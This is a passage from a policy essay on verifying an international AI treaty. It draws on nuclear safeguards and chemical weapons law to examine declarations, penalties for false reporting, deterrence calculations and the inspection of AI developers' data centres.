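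The protocol forbids the IAEA to check these declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so the IAEA does not audit them the way it audits the accounts of material. It can visit selected places to look for undeclared work or to settle a question about what the state has declared, usually with 24 hours' notice. If the state asks, the IAEA inspects under limits that protect secrets, an arrangement called managed access.

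These extra declarations allow the IAEA to reach its strongest finding, the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful use. It reached this conclusion for 75 states for 2025 and was still evaluating 63 others with protocols, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

The list of factory activities has become outdated, much as a compute threshold would. The IAEA's board can amend it on expert advice, and changes take effect after four months without each state having to agree to a new treaty. But *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (2022), a study by the Vienna research centre VCDNP, found that the board had not used this procedure in 25 years, although technology had changed. A fast amendment procedure can keep a list current only if member states start it.

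### The clause on private research

The protocol requires more of a state when its government is connected to the research. Article 2.a.(i) covers research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material and that the state has "funded, specifically authorized or controlled", or that others carry out on its behalf. The state "shall provide" a general description of this research and its location. For private research without any of these links, Article 2.b.(i) requires the state only to "make every reasonable effort" to supply the same information.

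The private clause is also narrower. The protocol covers government-backed research anywhere in the world, in seven fields including reactors and fuel manufacture. It covers private research only inside the country and only if it concerns enrichment, reprocessing or the treatment of certain highly radioactive waste. In both cases it excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research". Access requirements are also weaker than at nuclear sites. If the state cannot get inspectors into a private research centre, it must try to satisfy them by other means.

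This leniency makes sense because a government knows what research it funds but may not know what a small engineering firm is testing in a rented workshop, and some governments had no law that would let them ask. An absolute duty would have put them in breach for failing to report research they had never heard of. But the leniency also makes a breach very hard for other states to prove, since they would have to show that the government could reasonably have found the research and did not try.

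Declarations on research can still reveal a lot. In 2004, as it prepared its first declaration to the IAEA under its protocol, South Korea disclosed past enrichment experiments. But those experiments used nuclear material and took place at a government institute, so they did not test the clause on private research.

Copying this clause into an AI treaty would put the weakest duty on the most important activity. Private money pays for most work on large AI models, and much of that work, such as the search for more efficient training methods, could pass as basic research. In the imagined treaty, Developer A's government could say that it had written to the company and received no reply. If national law required a licence for each large training run, the run would arguably be "specifically authorized", and the state would owe a full declaration rather than a reasonable effort.

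### How the duties reach operators

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and fuel plants, imposes the accounting duties through its regulations. Operators must keep accounts of nuclear material and report transfers and balances to a national database that the NRC shares with the Department of Energy. As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States accepts safeguards voluntarily. It gives the IAEA a list of eligible civilian plants, and the IAEA chooses a few to inspect. The NRC still needs accounts from the other plants to guard against theft.

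The NRC's licences did not cover everything in the Additional Protocol, such as companies that make nuclear equipment but handle no uranium. Congress therefore passed the Additional Protocol Implementation Act in 2006, and the Commerce Department issued regulations and forms in October 2008. The United States waited for these rules before bringing its protocol into force in January 2009, more than ten years after signing it. It had joined the Chemical Weapons Convention before writing the rules to implement it. Writing the rules first avoided a period of breach, but other states waited a decade for American declarations.

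The Commerce Department's rules also made reporting mandatory for private research. Researchers must report relevant civilian work in the three sensitive fields even if the government has no part in it, using a separate form from the one for research with government involvement. A treaty that requires only a reasonable effort from the state can therefore lead to a legal obligation for a company, if the state's legislature chooses to create one.

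The UK government's protocol is narrower, covering research and manufacturing only where they have links to a state without nuclear weapons. It would not cover a purely domestic project to build better centrifuges. This restriction makes sense under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows Britain to have nuclear weapons. But if an AI treaty let its leading powers exempt domestic work in the same way, the other parties would not learn most of what they wanted to know.

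Britain long needed little law of its own on nuclear material accounts, because European rules applied to its operators. When it left the European Union and Euratom, it had to build a national system. The Nuclear Safeguards Act 2018 gave ministers the power to make safeguards regulations, which now require operators to keep accounts and report to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's nuclear inspectorate. The new system took over at the end of 2020. Britain also had to negotiate new agreements with the IAEA, because Euratom was a party to the old ones.

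### Euratom and ABACC

Euratom can reach companies without a national statute in between because its founding treaty of 1957 lets the European Commission make safeguards regulations that bind operators directly. A fuel factory in Spain, for example, sends its accounts to the Commission, whose inspectors check them on site. The Commission can also penalise companies. In 1990 it put a German fuel factory at Lingen under temporary administration after the factory had sent enriched uranium to the United States by mistake.

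The Commission does for the IAEA much of what a state system does elsewhere. This arrangement took long to negotiate because Euratom already had inspectors in the plants and did not want the IAEA to duplicate their work. The European Commission (1979) described one solution, the "joint teams" formula, under which inspectors from both organisations work together. By then, an older set of "rules and methods" no longer worked in its existing form. Updating it might have upset the compromises between the two organisations, so the Commission preferred to look for a different text.

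Even Euratom's direct powers are limited by its treaty. Under the protocol for its members without nuclear weapons (the long title begins *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria*), Euratom declares mines and certain stocks of uranium and thorium, but each state declares research and the manufacture of equipment. Euratom's authority is over nuclear material, and a workshop that makes centrifuge parts may not have any.

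A second layer of inspectors will not necessarily catch what the operator misses, either. At Thorp, Euratom had its own access to plant data and ran its own statistical tests, but Lyman found no indication that its inspectors noticed the leak before the operator did.

Brazil and Argentina were on much less friendly terms when they built their regional body. Both had developed enrichment in secret, and neither belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. ABACC runs a common accounting system and borrows inspectors from the two governments, with each country's inspectors checking the other's plants. A further agreement, in force since 1994, brought in the IAEA, which takes ABACC's work into account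 but draws its own conclusions.

A Brazilian official might go easy on a Brazilian plant, but an Argentine has little reason to, so cross-inspection solves a problem that no national authority can solve alone. The United States and China could in principle exchange AI inspectors in the same way, but the precedent is weaker than it looks. The presidents of Argentina and Brazil had already visited each other's secret enrichment plants in the late 1980s, so much of the trust came before ABACC. The two states also owned nearly all the plants, so neither government had to force a powerful private company to admit inspectors. Finally, ABACC audits only declared material, and three decades after the system began, neither country had accepted an Additional Protocol.

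### What could go into an AI ledger

AI chips suit this kind of accounting well because they are solid objects with serial numbers, and a few companies make the most advanced ones. A government could require each data centre to report its opening stock, deliveries, removals and closing stock, and foreign inspectors could count the chips in a random sample of racks. As with fuel assemblies, the balance should come to zero. Measurement error could not explain a shortfall of 5,000 chips, so someone would have to account for it. Smuggled chips that were never recorded would still not appear in the accounts, just as Iraq's secret nuclear programme did not.

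The number of chips limits how much a developer can compute, but not what it computes. A national authority could try to balance operations as well, by comparing what the chips could have done with the jobs in the operator's logs, but it would face the same problem as at Rokkasho. A developer with 100,000 chips can complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month, or roughly twelve such runs in a year. An error of about 8 per cent in the estimate of the chips' yearly output could therefore conceal a whole declarable run. With a million chips, an error of less than 1 per cent would be enough. Chips spend part of their time idle, waiting for data or under repair, so even an honest operator might struggle to keep the error below 1 per cent.

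Data and model weights are even harder to account for. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Nuclear accounting works because uranium that leaves one place must arrive in another. Reactors do create plutonium, and some of it later decays, but engineers can calculate the amounts. If an employee copies a model's weights, however, the original stays where it was, so the opening and closing stocks still match. A model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

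The same goes for the several million books that Developer A would rather not disclose. The company could leave the books out and declare its other datasets accurately, and the totals would still add up. It could also have another model rewrite the books, producing new text that matches no file on any list. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, can show that a dataset is the one the company declared, but not that the company used nothing else.

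For weights and data, an AI treaty would therefore have to reverse the priorities of INFCIRC/153, which puts accounting first and uses seals and cameras to support it. Inspectors would gain more from controlling what leaves a site, for example by limiting how fast data can leave a building that holds a model's weights. Such a limit might have to be in place from the day training began, because inspectors taking inventory later could not find a copy that had already left.

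## Punishing false declarations

Inspectors could count Developer A's chips, but they would have to rely on the company's declarations for much of what it did with them. Those declarations are more credible if national law makes lying to the government a crime, or at least imposes a large financial penalty for it.

### What the offence needs

Suppose Developer A tells its national authority that its largest training run last year used 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the treaty's threshold, when the run really used 2 × 10^26. A court can punish the company only if the law gave it a duty to answer. Under Britain's *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, a minister creates such a duty by serving a notice, and a company that ignores the notice "without reasonable excuse" risks a fine. The American Act of 1998 instead relies on standing regulations, which, according to OpenJurist's *Chemical Weapons Convention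 Implementation*, must cover everyone in the country who makes, uses, imports or exports a chemical subject to the convention, or plans to.

The prosecutor must also prove that the answer was false, which takes records. If Developer A deleted its logs after the run, the best remaining evidence might be an engineer's memory. The American regulations require every company they cover to keep records and let officials see them. In Britain the duty begins only when the minister serves a notice, and a notice served after a training run cannot recover logs that have already been deleted. An AI statute should therefore impose the duty before any run starts. Both countries punish failure to keep required records as a separate offence, which helps because it is easier to prove that logs are missing than that someone lied.

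The hardest part to prove is usually what the company knew. The British Act punishes only a person who "knowingly" makes a false or misleading statement. Other British regulations, made in June 2017 and reproduced by Better Regulation (2017), also punish someone who is reckless about whether the information is false, with the same maximum of two years in prison. A manager at Developer A might avoid asking how many operations the run used, or accept a low estimate from the team that wanted to stay under the threshold. That manager may not have known the figure was false but could still have been reckless.

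A strict offence would require proof only that the figure was wrong. It would easily catch the manager, but also honest companies whose estimates were slightly off. A sensible compromise would be a modest civil penalty for any wrong figure that the company fails to correct, and prison for knowing or reckless falsehoods. The Bureau of Export Administration's draft rules of 1999 let chemical companies correct their declarations by filing amended ones.

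The law must also settle whose knowledge counts as the company's. English courts have traditionally counted only the knowledge of someone senior enough to be its "directing mind", so a company could escape liability if only a junior engineer knew a declaration was false. Under Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, the knowledge of any director, employee or agent acting within their authority is enough. The company can avoid responsibility for that person's conduct by proving it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

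Finally, in both Britain and the United States, a politician responsible for the national declaration has a say in whether to penalise a company for making it false. The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* requires the Secretary of State's consent to prosecute a false chemical return in Britain, except in Scotland. In practice, this means the energy secretary, whose department also runs the national authority. In the United States, according to *Part 719* of its regulations, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) investigates and drafts civil charges, and the State Department issues them. An administrative judge hears the case, but the US Secretary of State, who also directs the American national authority, can change or cancel the decision within 30 days. The US Secretary of State has less control than the British minister, because the Justice Department decides on criminal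 charges separately.

### British and American penalties

The American chemical Act punishes anyone who wilfully fails to submit a report or keep a record, but it contains no offence of submitting a false report. A prosecutor could argue that a false report is not a report "in accordance with" the Act, but it would be simpler to use section 1001 of Title 18, the general law on lying to the federal government. That section, reproduced in govinfo's *Statements or entries generally*, covers anyone who "knowingly and willfully" makes a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. A false statement is material if it could influence an official decision. A date that is wrong by a day might not qualify, but a figure that moves a training run below the reporting threshold would.

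Section 1001 also covers hiding a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", which might apply to a developer that reports one run as two. The United States would therefore not need a new offence of lying about AI if a federal rule required developers to report to a federal office. Section 1001 would generally not cover a report made only to a state government, such as California's.

| Law | Conduct | Maximum financial penalty for a company | Maximum prison term for an individual |
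|---|---|---|---|
| British Act | Knowingly false or misleading statement | Unlimited fine | 2 years |
| British Act | No answer or no records, without reasonable excuse | Unlimited fine | None |
| American chemical Act | Wilful failure to report or keep records | Civil penalty of $9,624 per violation, plus a possible criminal fine | 1 year |
| American chemical Act | Wilfully blocking an inspection | Civil penalty of $48,119 per violation per day, plus a possible criminal fine | 1 year |
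| Section 1001 | Knowing and wilful material falsehood | Ordinarily $500,000 | 5 years |

Any criminal court in England and Wales can impose the unlimited British fines, but the lower courts in Scotland and Northern Ireland can fine only up to a set cap. The American civil amounts come from eCFR's *Recordkeeping and Inspection Requirements*, in the online federal regulations. Congress set them at $5,000 and $25,000 in 1998, and agencies have since raised them for inflation. The 2025 amounts still apply in 2026. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that the White House budget office cancelled the next increase because a government shutdown prevented statisticians from producing the price data for October 2025. The usual $500,000 ceiling under section 1001 appears in the Department of Justice's *False Statements*, a guide for prosecutors.

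Congress set lighter penalties for violating chemical reporting duties than for violating comparable duties. Under the American law on the nuclear Additional Protocol, failing to keep records or submit reports can bring five years in prison, according to CustomsMobile (2008), and a civil penalty of up to $39,106. The maximum civil penalty for violating export controls is $374,474, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Adjustments for Inflation* (2024), or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. A company that exports a chemical without a licence can owe about 39 times as much as one that refuses to declare its production.

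The chemical Act also sets harsher penalties for officials who leak company data than for managers who withhold it. An American official who wilfully discloses a company's confidential data faces up to five years in prison, while a manager who wilfully withholds data from the government faces up to one. Congress was evidently more worried about stolen trade secrets than about missing declarations. In Britain, the maximum is two years for both leaking a company's information and lying in a return.

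British law gives a company with something serious to hide a reason to stay silent, because lying can lead to prison and silence cannot. But silence alerts officials, who can then ask a magistrate for a warrant to search the premises and seize documents. American courts can order a company to file its report.

### How often governments have used them

Published cases of governments punishing false chemical returns are hard to find. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance* warns British companies that it can prosecute them and gives three past examples: a man's imprisonment over a ricin plot (2015), the first prosecution for producing a chemical weapon (2010) and a fine for exporting without a licence (2007). The list isn't exhaustive, but if Britain had ever convicted a company of filing a false return, that would have been the most relevant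 example to include. The department's report to Parliament for 2025 covers declarations, inspections and licences but mentions no prosecutions or penalties.

American law does not require an official count either. The president must report to Congress each year on chemical inspections, including the names of the companies that filed, the cost of inspections and any claims of lost trade secrets, but need not cover false declarations or the penalties for them. The best-known prosecution under the Act did not involve industry. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania woman, was prosecuted for spreading toxic chemicals on the door handle and letterbox of her husband's lover, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover her conduct.

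Nuclear regulators have penalised companies for losing control of material, which they can prove without showing that anyone lied. In 2002 the NRC sought a fine of $288,000 over two spent fuel rods missing from the Millstone power station in Connecticut. After the leak at Thorp, a British court fined the operator £500,000 for breaking the safety conditions of its licence. In 1990 Euratom acted against the Lingen factory after a mistaken shipment.

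Cases over false chemical returns appear to be rare. This may be because companies are honest, because officials prefer to correct errors quietly, or because nobody detects the lies. Honesty is a plausible explanation, since a chemical company usually has little to gain from hiding lawful production. OPCW inspectors also left no unresolved issues after their five visits to Britain in 2025.

But only three of those visits were to industrial sites, while companies made 75 filings for Schedule 2 sites and plants producing discrete organic chemicals, so a typical filer had roughly a 4 per cent chance of a visit. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, inspectors do not routinely visit sites that contribute only to national totals. Even declared sites can fall below the inspection threshold, since a plant must declare thiodiglycol above one tonne a year but routine inspections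 begin at ten tonnes.

### When a lie pays

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in 1968. A company that cares only about money will not lie if

probability of detection × penalty > gain from the lie.

Suppose Developer A, which has a yearly turnover of $40 billion, expects to gain $100 million by hiding its training run from competitors, and the government has a 30 per cent chance of detecting its false declaration. These figures are invented to illustrate how much the form of the penalty matters. AI statutes include both flat caps of $1 million and caps of 3 per cent of turnover.

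| Penalty | Expected cost at 30% detection | Detection chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $9,624, the American civil cap for a chemical report | $2,887 | None is enough |
| $500,000, the usual cap under section 1001 | $150,000 | None is enough |
| $1 million | $0.3 million | None is enough |
| $200 million, twice the gain | $60 million | More than 50% |
| $333 million | $100 million | 30% (break-even) |
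| $1.2 billion, 3% of turnover | $360 million | More than 8.3% |

Better inspections cannot make up for a low cap on penalties. Even if Developer A were certain to be caught, a maximum penalty of $1 million would leave it $99 million ahead. Charging each false report separately under the chemical Act would not help much, because reaching the break-even penalty would take about 35,000 violations at $9,624 each. Developer A could also openly block inspectors for more than five and a half years, at $48,119 a day, before its civil penalties exceeded $100 million, unless a court ordered it to let them in or a prosecutor brought criminal charges.

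American criminal law allows fines above the usual caps. BIS notes that courts can base a fine on the gain or loss from an offence, generally up to twice that amount. In 2017 Volkswagen paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion after admitting that it had cheated on American emissions tests and lied to regulators. But a fine of twice the gain deters only a company that thinks it will probably be caught. If the chance of detection is 30 per cent, the fine has to be more than 3.3 times the gain to deter.

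The penalty can be smaller if a company that is caught also loses what it gained. Developer A would then break even at a penalty of $233 million, because it keeps the $100 million only in the 70 per cent of cases where nobody finds out. A court could not easily take back this gain, though, because competitors who learn about the run a year late cannot recover that year.

A fine set as a percentage of turnover works well against Developer A but poorly against a start-up that trains its models with investors' money. If the start-up has sales of $100 million, a 3 per cent fine is $3 million, and the expected cost of lying falls to $0.9 million even if the secret is worth just as much. A statute could avoid this by setting the maximum fine at the highest of a share of turnover, a multiple of the gain and a multiple of the training run's cost.

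The same calculation makes the low chemical penalties look more reasonable. At a 30 per cent chance of detection, the American cap of $9,624 deters any lie worth less than about $2,900. That may be enough to deter a company that only wants to avoid a few days of paperwork, but an AI developer could be lying to protect its lead over its rivals.

### What the calculation leaves out

Losing permission to operate can cost far more than a fine. If a suspension of large training runs reduced Developer A's sales by 1 per cent for a year, the developer would lose $400 million. With a 30 per cent chance of detection, the expected cost would be $120 million, which is already more than the gain.

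The chemical laws make little use of such sanctions against false returns. American companies can lose their export rights under the chemical rules only after a conviction for a chemical weapons offence, such as making or using a chemical weapon. A British minister can revoke a licence, but companies need one only for Schedule 1 chemicals. In 2025, 11 organisations received licences to make, hold or use them, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. Australia has more leverage over ordinary industry because it also requires revocable permits for larger Schedule 2 and 3 plants. An AI statute that required a licence for each large run would give the government similar leverage over developers. But a government that relies on a developer's models, or wants the developer to stay ahead of foreign rivals, may be more reluctant to suspend its licence than to impose a fine.

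Personal liability changes the incentives of a manager who might otherwise hide a run, collect a bonus for it and leave the shareholders to pay the company's fine. Under the British Act, directors and managers are guilty along with the company if they consented to its offence, connived at it or allowed it through neglect. Neglect is the broadest ground because it can cover a director who never checked the return, even though the company's own offence requires a knowing lie. Section 1001 also applies to individuals, and five years in prison may deter a manager who wouldn't be deterred by a $1 million fine on the company. But the prosecutor has to prove that person's part in the lie beyond reasonable doubt, which is difficult if one team measured the run, another wrote the return and a lawyer signed it.

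The calculation also assumes that the government punishes every lie it detects with the maximum penalty. In reality, Developer A's chance of being punished is the chance of discovery multiplied by the chance that someone brings a case and the chance that the case succeeds. If officials discover 30 per cent of lies, bring charges over half of those and win 80 per cent of the cases, the chance of punishment is 12 per cent. The fine of $1.2 billion then has an expected cost of $144 million, which is still enough to deter lying. If officials bring charges over only one in five of the lies they discover, the expected cost falls to about $58 million and lying becomes profitable again.

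Actual penalties are often below the maximum, too. An American judge setting a civil penalty under the chemical Act must consider the company's ability to pay, its culpability, its past violations and whether it had an internal compliance programme. Delay can rule out a criminal case, because federal prosecutors generally have five years from the offence to bring charges.

Officials may also be reluctant to prosecute because, if Developer A's declaration was false, the government's declaration to the treaty body was probably false too, and a public trial would reveal it. The problem is worse when the government runs the project. The British Act does not make the Crown criminally liable, but a court can declare its conduct unlawful. Individual officials can be prosecuted, though outside Scotland this again requires a minister's consent.

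Other parties to the treaty can read the maximum fine in the statute, but they have to guess how likely a minister is to allow a case against a valued company. That likelihood can also change after an election or a large military contract. A statute could reduce the uncertainty by letting an independent prosecutor decide and by requiring the national authority to publish each year how many declarations it questioned, corrected and referred for prosecution.

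## Letting foreign inspectors into private premises

Penalties deter false declarations only if someone can discover the falsehood, which often requires visiting the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges states, but not companies, to admit OPCW inspectors, so a national statute has to give officials the power to make private companies let them in.

Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 obliges companies, universities and individuals to give inspectors access, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero. The UK government's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, warns that a site can be prosecuted for keeping inspectors out of places they need to see. In the United States, the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, lets an owner refuse consent "for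 any reason or no reason". Federal officials must then ask a judge for a warrant.

### A routine inspection in Texas

A hypothetical plant near Houston makes 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, above the ten-tonne threshold for routine inspections. The OPCW must notify the US national authority at least 48 hours before its inspectors reach the plant. The national authority then has about six hours to send the owner a written notice with the inspectors' names and the reason the OPCW chose the site. BIS separately asks the plant for consent. If the plant does not agree within four hours, BIS seeks a warrant, according to its *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*.

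BIS officials escort the inspectors throughout and can send an advance team to help the plant prepare, free of charge. The U.S. Code also requires an FBI agent to join every visit to a private plant. It bars employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, so a manager can admit the OPCW without also admitting officials who might fine the plant for environmental or safety violations. The president may object to an individual inspector, and no court can review the objection.

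The visit starts with a briefing by the plant's staff, which may last up to three hours. The inspectors then tour the reactors, stores, laboratories and waste treatment areas, and they may take photographs and interview employees. They also check the declaration against production records, invoices and delivery notes. The British guide calls this check a mass balance, in which purchases, production, sales, waste and losses must balance, much as in nuclear accounting. The inspectors have 96 hours at a Schedule 2 plant and 24 hours at a Schedule 3 plant or an ordinary organic chemicals plant.

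The American government and the OPCW usually set out how inspectors will work at a Schedule 2 site in a facility agreement. The company may watch the negotiations and comment on the draft. Even after the two sides sign, the company can refuse consent to the next inspection and make the government get a warrant.

Several rules protect the plant's secrets. Inspectors may not see financial, pricing, personnel or research data unless the convention requires it. They may not see technology under American arms export controls without the government's permission. For everything else, companies can use managed access. The British guide suggests covering equipment unrelated to the inspection, logging off computers, and limiting how many inspectors enter a sensitive room. A company can also let inspectors pick one building or filing cabinet at random instead of opening them all. The guide advises firms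 to use these measures sparingly, because routine use looks suspicious, and a firm that uses them must still show that it complies.

Inspectors also occasionally take samples. At an American plant, the owner decides whether its staff or the inspectors draw the sample, and the analysis normally tests only for undeclared scheduled chemicals. In Britain, before the inspectors leave, officials check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives.

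Within 24 hours of finishing, the inspectors go through their preliminary findings with the company and its government. Small errors, such as an outdated company name, are common. An undeclared plant is more serious, and the government has to correct its declaration. The worst finding is an "uncertainty", meaning the inspectors could not reach a conclusion because of missing records or lack of access. This is very rare, but all the convention's members hear of it, so one uncooperative company can make its country look non-compliant.

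### What the American constitution requires

The warrant procedure comes from the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and allows warrants only on "probable cause". For a criminal search, this means a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. Routine OPCW inspections cannot meet that standard because they cover plants that nobody suspects of wrongdoing. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, warned that companies might sue to keep inspectors out and so delay the treaty. The report discussed two solutions.

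One option was to inspect without warrants. The Supreme Court had allowed this for some heavily regulated businesses, including mines in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981). In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it required such inspections to serve a substantial government interest, to need to take place without a warrant, and to be certain and regular. It was unclear whether chemical plants qualified. Edward Tanzman, a legal scholar at Argonne National Laboratory, proposed that American officials first inspect declared plants regularly, so that owners would no longer expect privacy there. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that the government could afford this, since it might take thousands of domestic inspections to justify far fewer international ones.

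The other solution was the administrative warrant, which the Supreme Court had described in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a case about workplace safety. To get one, officials need only show that they chose the business under a neutral plan. Critics replied that the OPCW's choices are not fully neutral, because it prefers plants that are easy to misuse. Supporters answered that this preference is still different from suspecting a particular plant, and that advance notice makes the visit less arbitrary.

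Congress chose administrative warrants, which require the government to show a judge that the plant has to report and is open to routine inspection, and that the OPCW followed its own procedures in choosing it. For Schedule 3 and unlisted organic chemicals, the OPCW chooses plants by a weighted random draw. The government must also show that the visit will not take the country above 20 routine inspections a year in those two categories. If the paperwork is in order, the judge must issue the warrant promptly, normally without hearing the owner. Anyone who wilfully blocks the inspection after that commits an offence. US rules in the eCFR set out the same sequence of consent and administrative warrant for IAEA visits to private sites under the Additional Protocol.

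Even when inspectors have a warrant, the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to incriminate themselves, so a plant manager must be free to refuse to answer some questions. Some lawyers also wanted a rule barring prosecutors from using what inspectors saw to prove unrelated crimes, which would have given companies that complied with the treaty less reason to fear a visit. Others objected that such a rule would protect polluters.

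### The challenge inspections that nobody has requested

Routine inspections cover only declared sites. If a state party suspects that another is making nerve agent in an undeclared warehouse, it can request a challenge inspection of any place in the suspected country. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. Under BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures*, challenge inspections of private sites in the United States require at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land and can last up to 84 hours.

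The owner again has four hours to consent. If the owner refuses, the government needs a criminal search warrant rather than an administrative one, because the visit is based on suspicion. It must show probable cause to believe that someone has broken the 1998 Act. The Office of Technology Assessment foresaw that the accusing state might have to reveal secret intelligence to persuade the judge, and that the delay could spoil an inspection that depends on speed. The government also has a conflict of interest, because it has to argue for the warrant while it is itself under accusation.

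If the judge refuses the warrant, the United States has not necessarily broken the treaty. American negotiators obtained a clause that lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on searches when it grants access to a challenged site. The state must still make every reasonable effort to settle the suspicion another way.

These rules remain untested. By July 2025 no state party had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments asked the OPCW for improvised missions instead, in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. No government requested a challenge inspection even after the chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies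 should have done so instead of launching air strikes.

States are reluctant to request inspections, probably in large part because a request amounts to a public accusation and the accuser looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The right to demand an inspection may still deter some cheating, but the absence of requests does not show how much. Preparations for inspections have also suffered. In 2025, 51 states had not told the OPCW which airports or other entry points its inspectors should use, and 107 had supplied no information on radio frequencies.

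Routine work is much busier. The OPCW (2025) carried out 200 industry inspections in 2024:

| Type of site | Inspections | Inspector days | Days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 229 | 21 |
| Schedule 2 | 42 | 755 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 98 | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | 137 | 1,141 | 8 |

More than two-thirds of the visits went to plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. Keeping up this pace takes money. Deutsch (2026) reported in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid its dues.

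### How the United States narrowed the treaty

Congress also used the 1998 Act to take back part of what the United States had promised. Section 6727 of the U.S. Code lets the president refuse a request to inspect "any facility" in the country after deciding that the inspection may threaten national security interests. This power covers both routine and challenge inspections. The convention contains no such right, so a refusal could be legal under U.S. law and still breach the convention.

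Another section forbids sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. If inspectors found a suspicious residue in Texas, they would therefore have to have it analyzed in the United States, the accused country. Britain allows samples to go to OPCW-designated laboratories, but only as a last resort.

The Act also exempts some chemicals from reports and routine inspections. Mixtures are exempt if they contain less than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical. Britain's 1996 regulations had set the cut-off at 10 per cent for both. The Act also exempts unlisted organic chemicals that arise only as by-products in waste, which spared paper mills in particular. Critics thought the wording of this exemption was too broad and feared it would rule out a useful and unobtrusive way of taking samples.

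Supporters of the convention objected most to the refusal power and the sample ban. *Chemical Weapons Convention: Issues for Congress* (Congressional Research Service, 2003) describes their concern that other countries could cite the American precedent to adopt the same exemptions. The refusal power might encourage them to do so even if no president ever used it. Iran or Russia could then close a site on national security grounds, and the United States would be in a weak position to object. Britain did not follow the American example. According to its guide for companies, states cannot refuse an inspection or sampling.

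Defenders of these provisions have a reasonable concern about protecting military and commercial secrets. A sample can reveal a catalyst or a recipe as well as a banned chemical, and inspectors may come from rival countries. But the convention already allowed managed access, and the American rules limit what inspectors may test for, so a total ban on exporting samples adds little protection and makes the results less credible abroad.

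Defenders can also argue that the Senate would not have approved the treaty without such concessions. The vote was 74 to 26, and approval needed two-thirds, so losing eight supporters would have defeated it. Senators had attached 28 agreed conditions, including the sample ban and the warrant rules. The argument is much weaker for the refusal power, which is not among the conditions the Congressional Research Service lists. It was in the implementing bill, which the Senate passed a month after approving the treaty. Some supporters accepted the bill in the hope of improving it later, but Congress enacted the same text in 1998.

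There is no public record of a president using the refusal power. No state has requested a challenge inspection, so a president could only have refused a routine one. The OPCW would know about such a refusal, but the American public might not. The president's yearly report to Congress must describe inspections that other countries disrupted or delayed, but it need not list those the president refused.

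A similar clause would do more damage in an AI treaty. Governments can plausibly link almost any large data centre to national security, so the exception could cover most of the sites that other parties want to inspect. If the Senate insisted on a refusal power, the statute could at least require the president to notify the treaty body of each refusal, explain it and offer another way to answer the inspectors' question.

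### What inspectors would need from a developer

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the checking of a declaration like Developer A's into separate tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the declared work took place as described, and that the chips in known data centres did no other work that the developer should have declared. Someone must also look for hidden data centres, but visiting a declared site can help only with the first two tasks.

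The measures from chemical plants suggest how a visit might work:

| What inspectors check | What the developer wants to protect | Managed access that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster logs, which record the jobs each chip ran | Customers' work and future projects | Inspectors pick entries at random, and staff mask the names |
| Training code | Methods that rivals could copy | Inspectors read selected parts in a closed room, on the developer's computer |
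| Data records | Personal data and details of commercial deals | Inspectors see a list of sources and a random sample with personal details removed |
| Model weights | The model itself | The weights stay on secured computers, and inspectors see only the test result |

Random selection can work well even if inspectors see few records. Suppose Developer A's logs contain 2,000 entries and it has disguised an undeclared run as 40 ordinary jobs. If inspectors choose 100 entries at random and recognise any false ones among them, they have about an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the developer disguised the run as a single job, the chance would be only 5 per cent, so inspectors should also examine every large job.

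Advance notice is a bigger problem for AI inspections than for chemical ones. Traces of a nerve agent can stay in pipes and seals after a clean-up, but an engineer can rewrite a log within the 48 hours before a routine visit. A challenge inspection would leave even more time, because the Chemical Weapons Convention gives the inspected state up to 108 hours after the inspectors land to grant access to the site. An AI statute could make developers send a cryptographic fingerprint of their logs to the treaty body every day, which would let inspectors detect any later change without revealing anything about the work.

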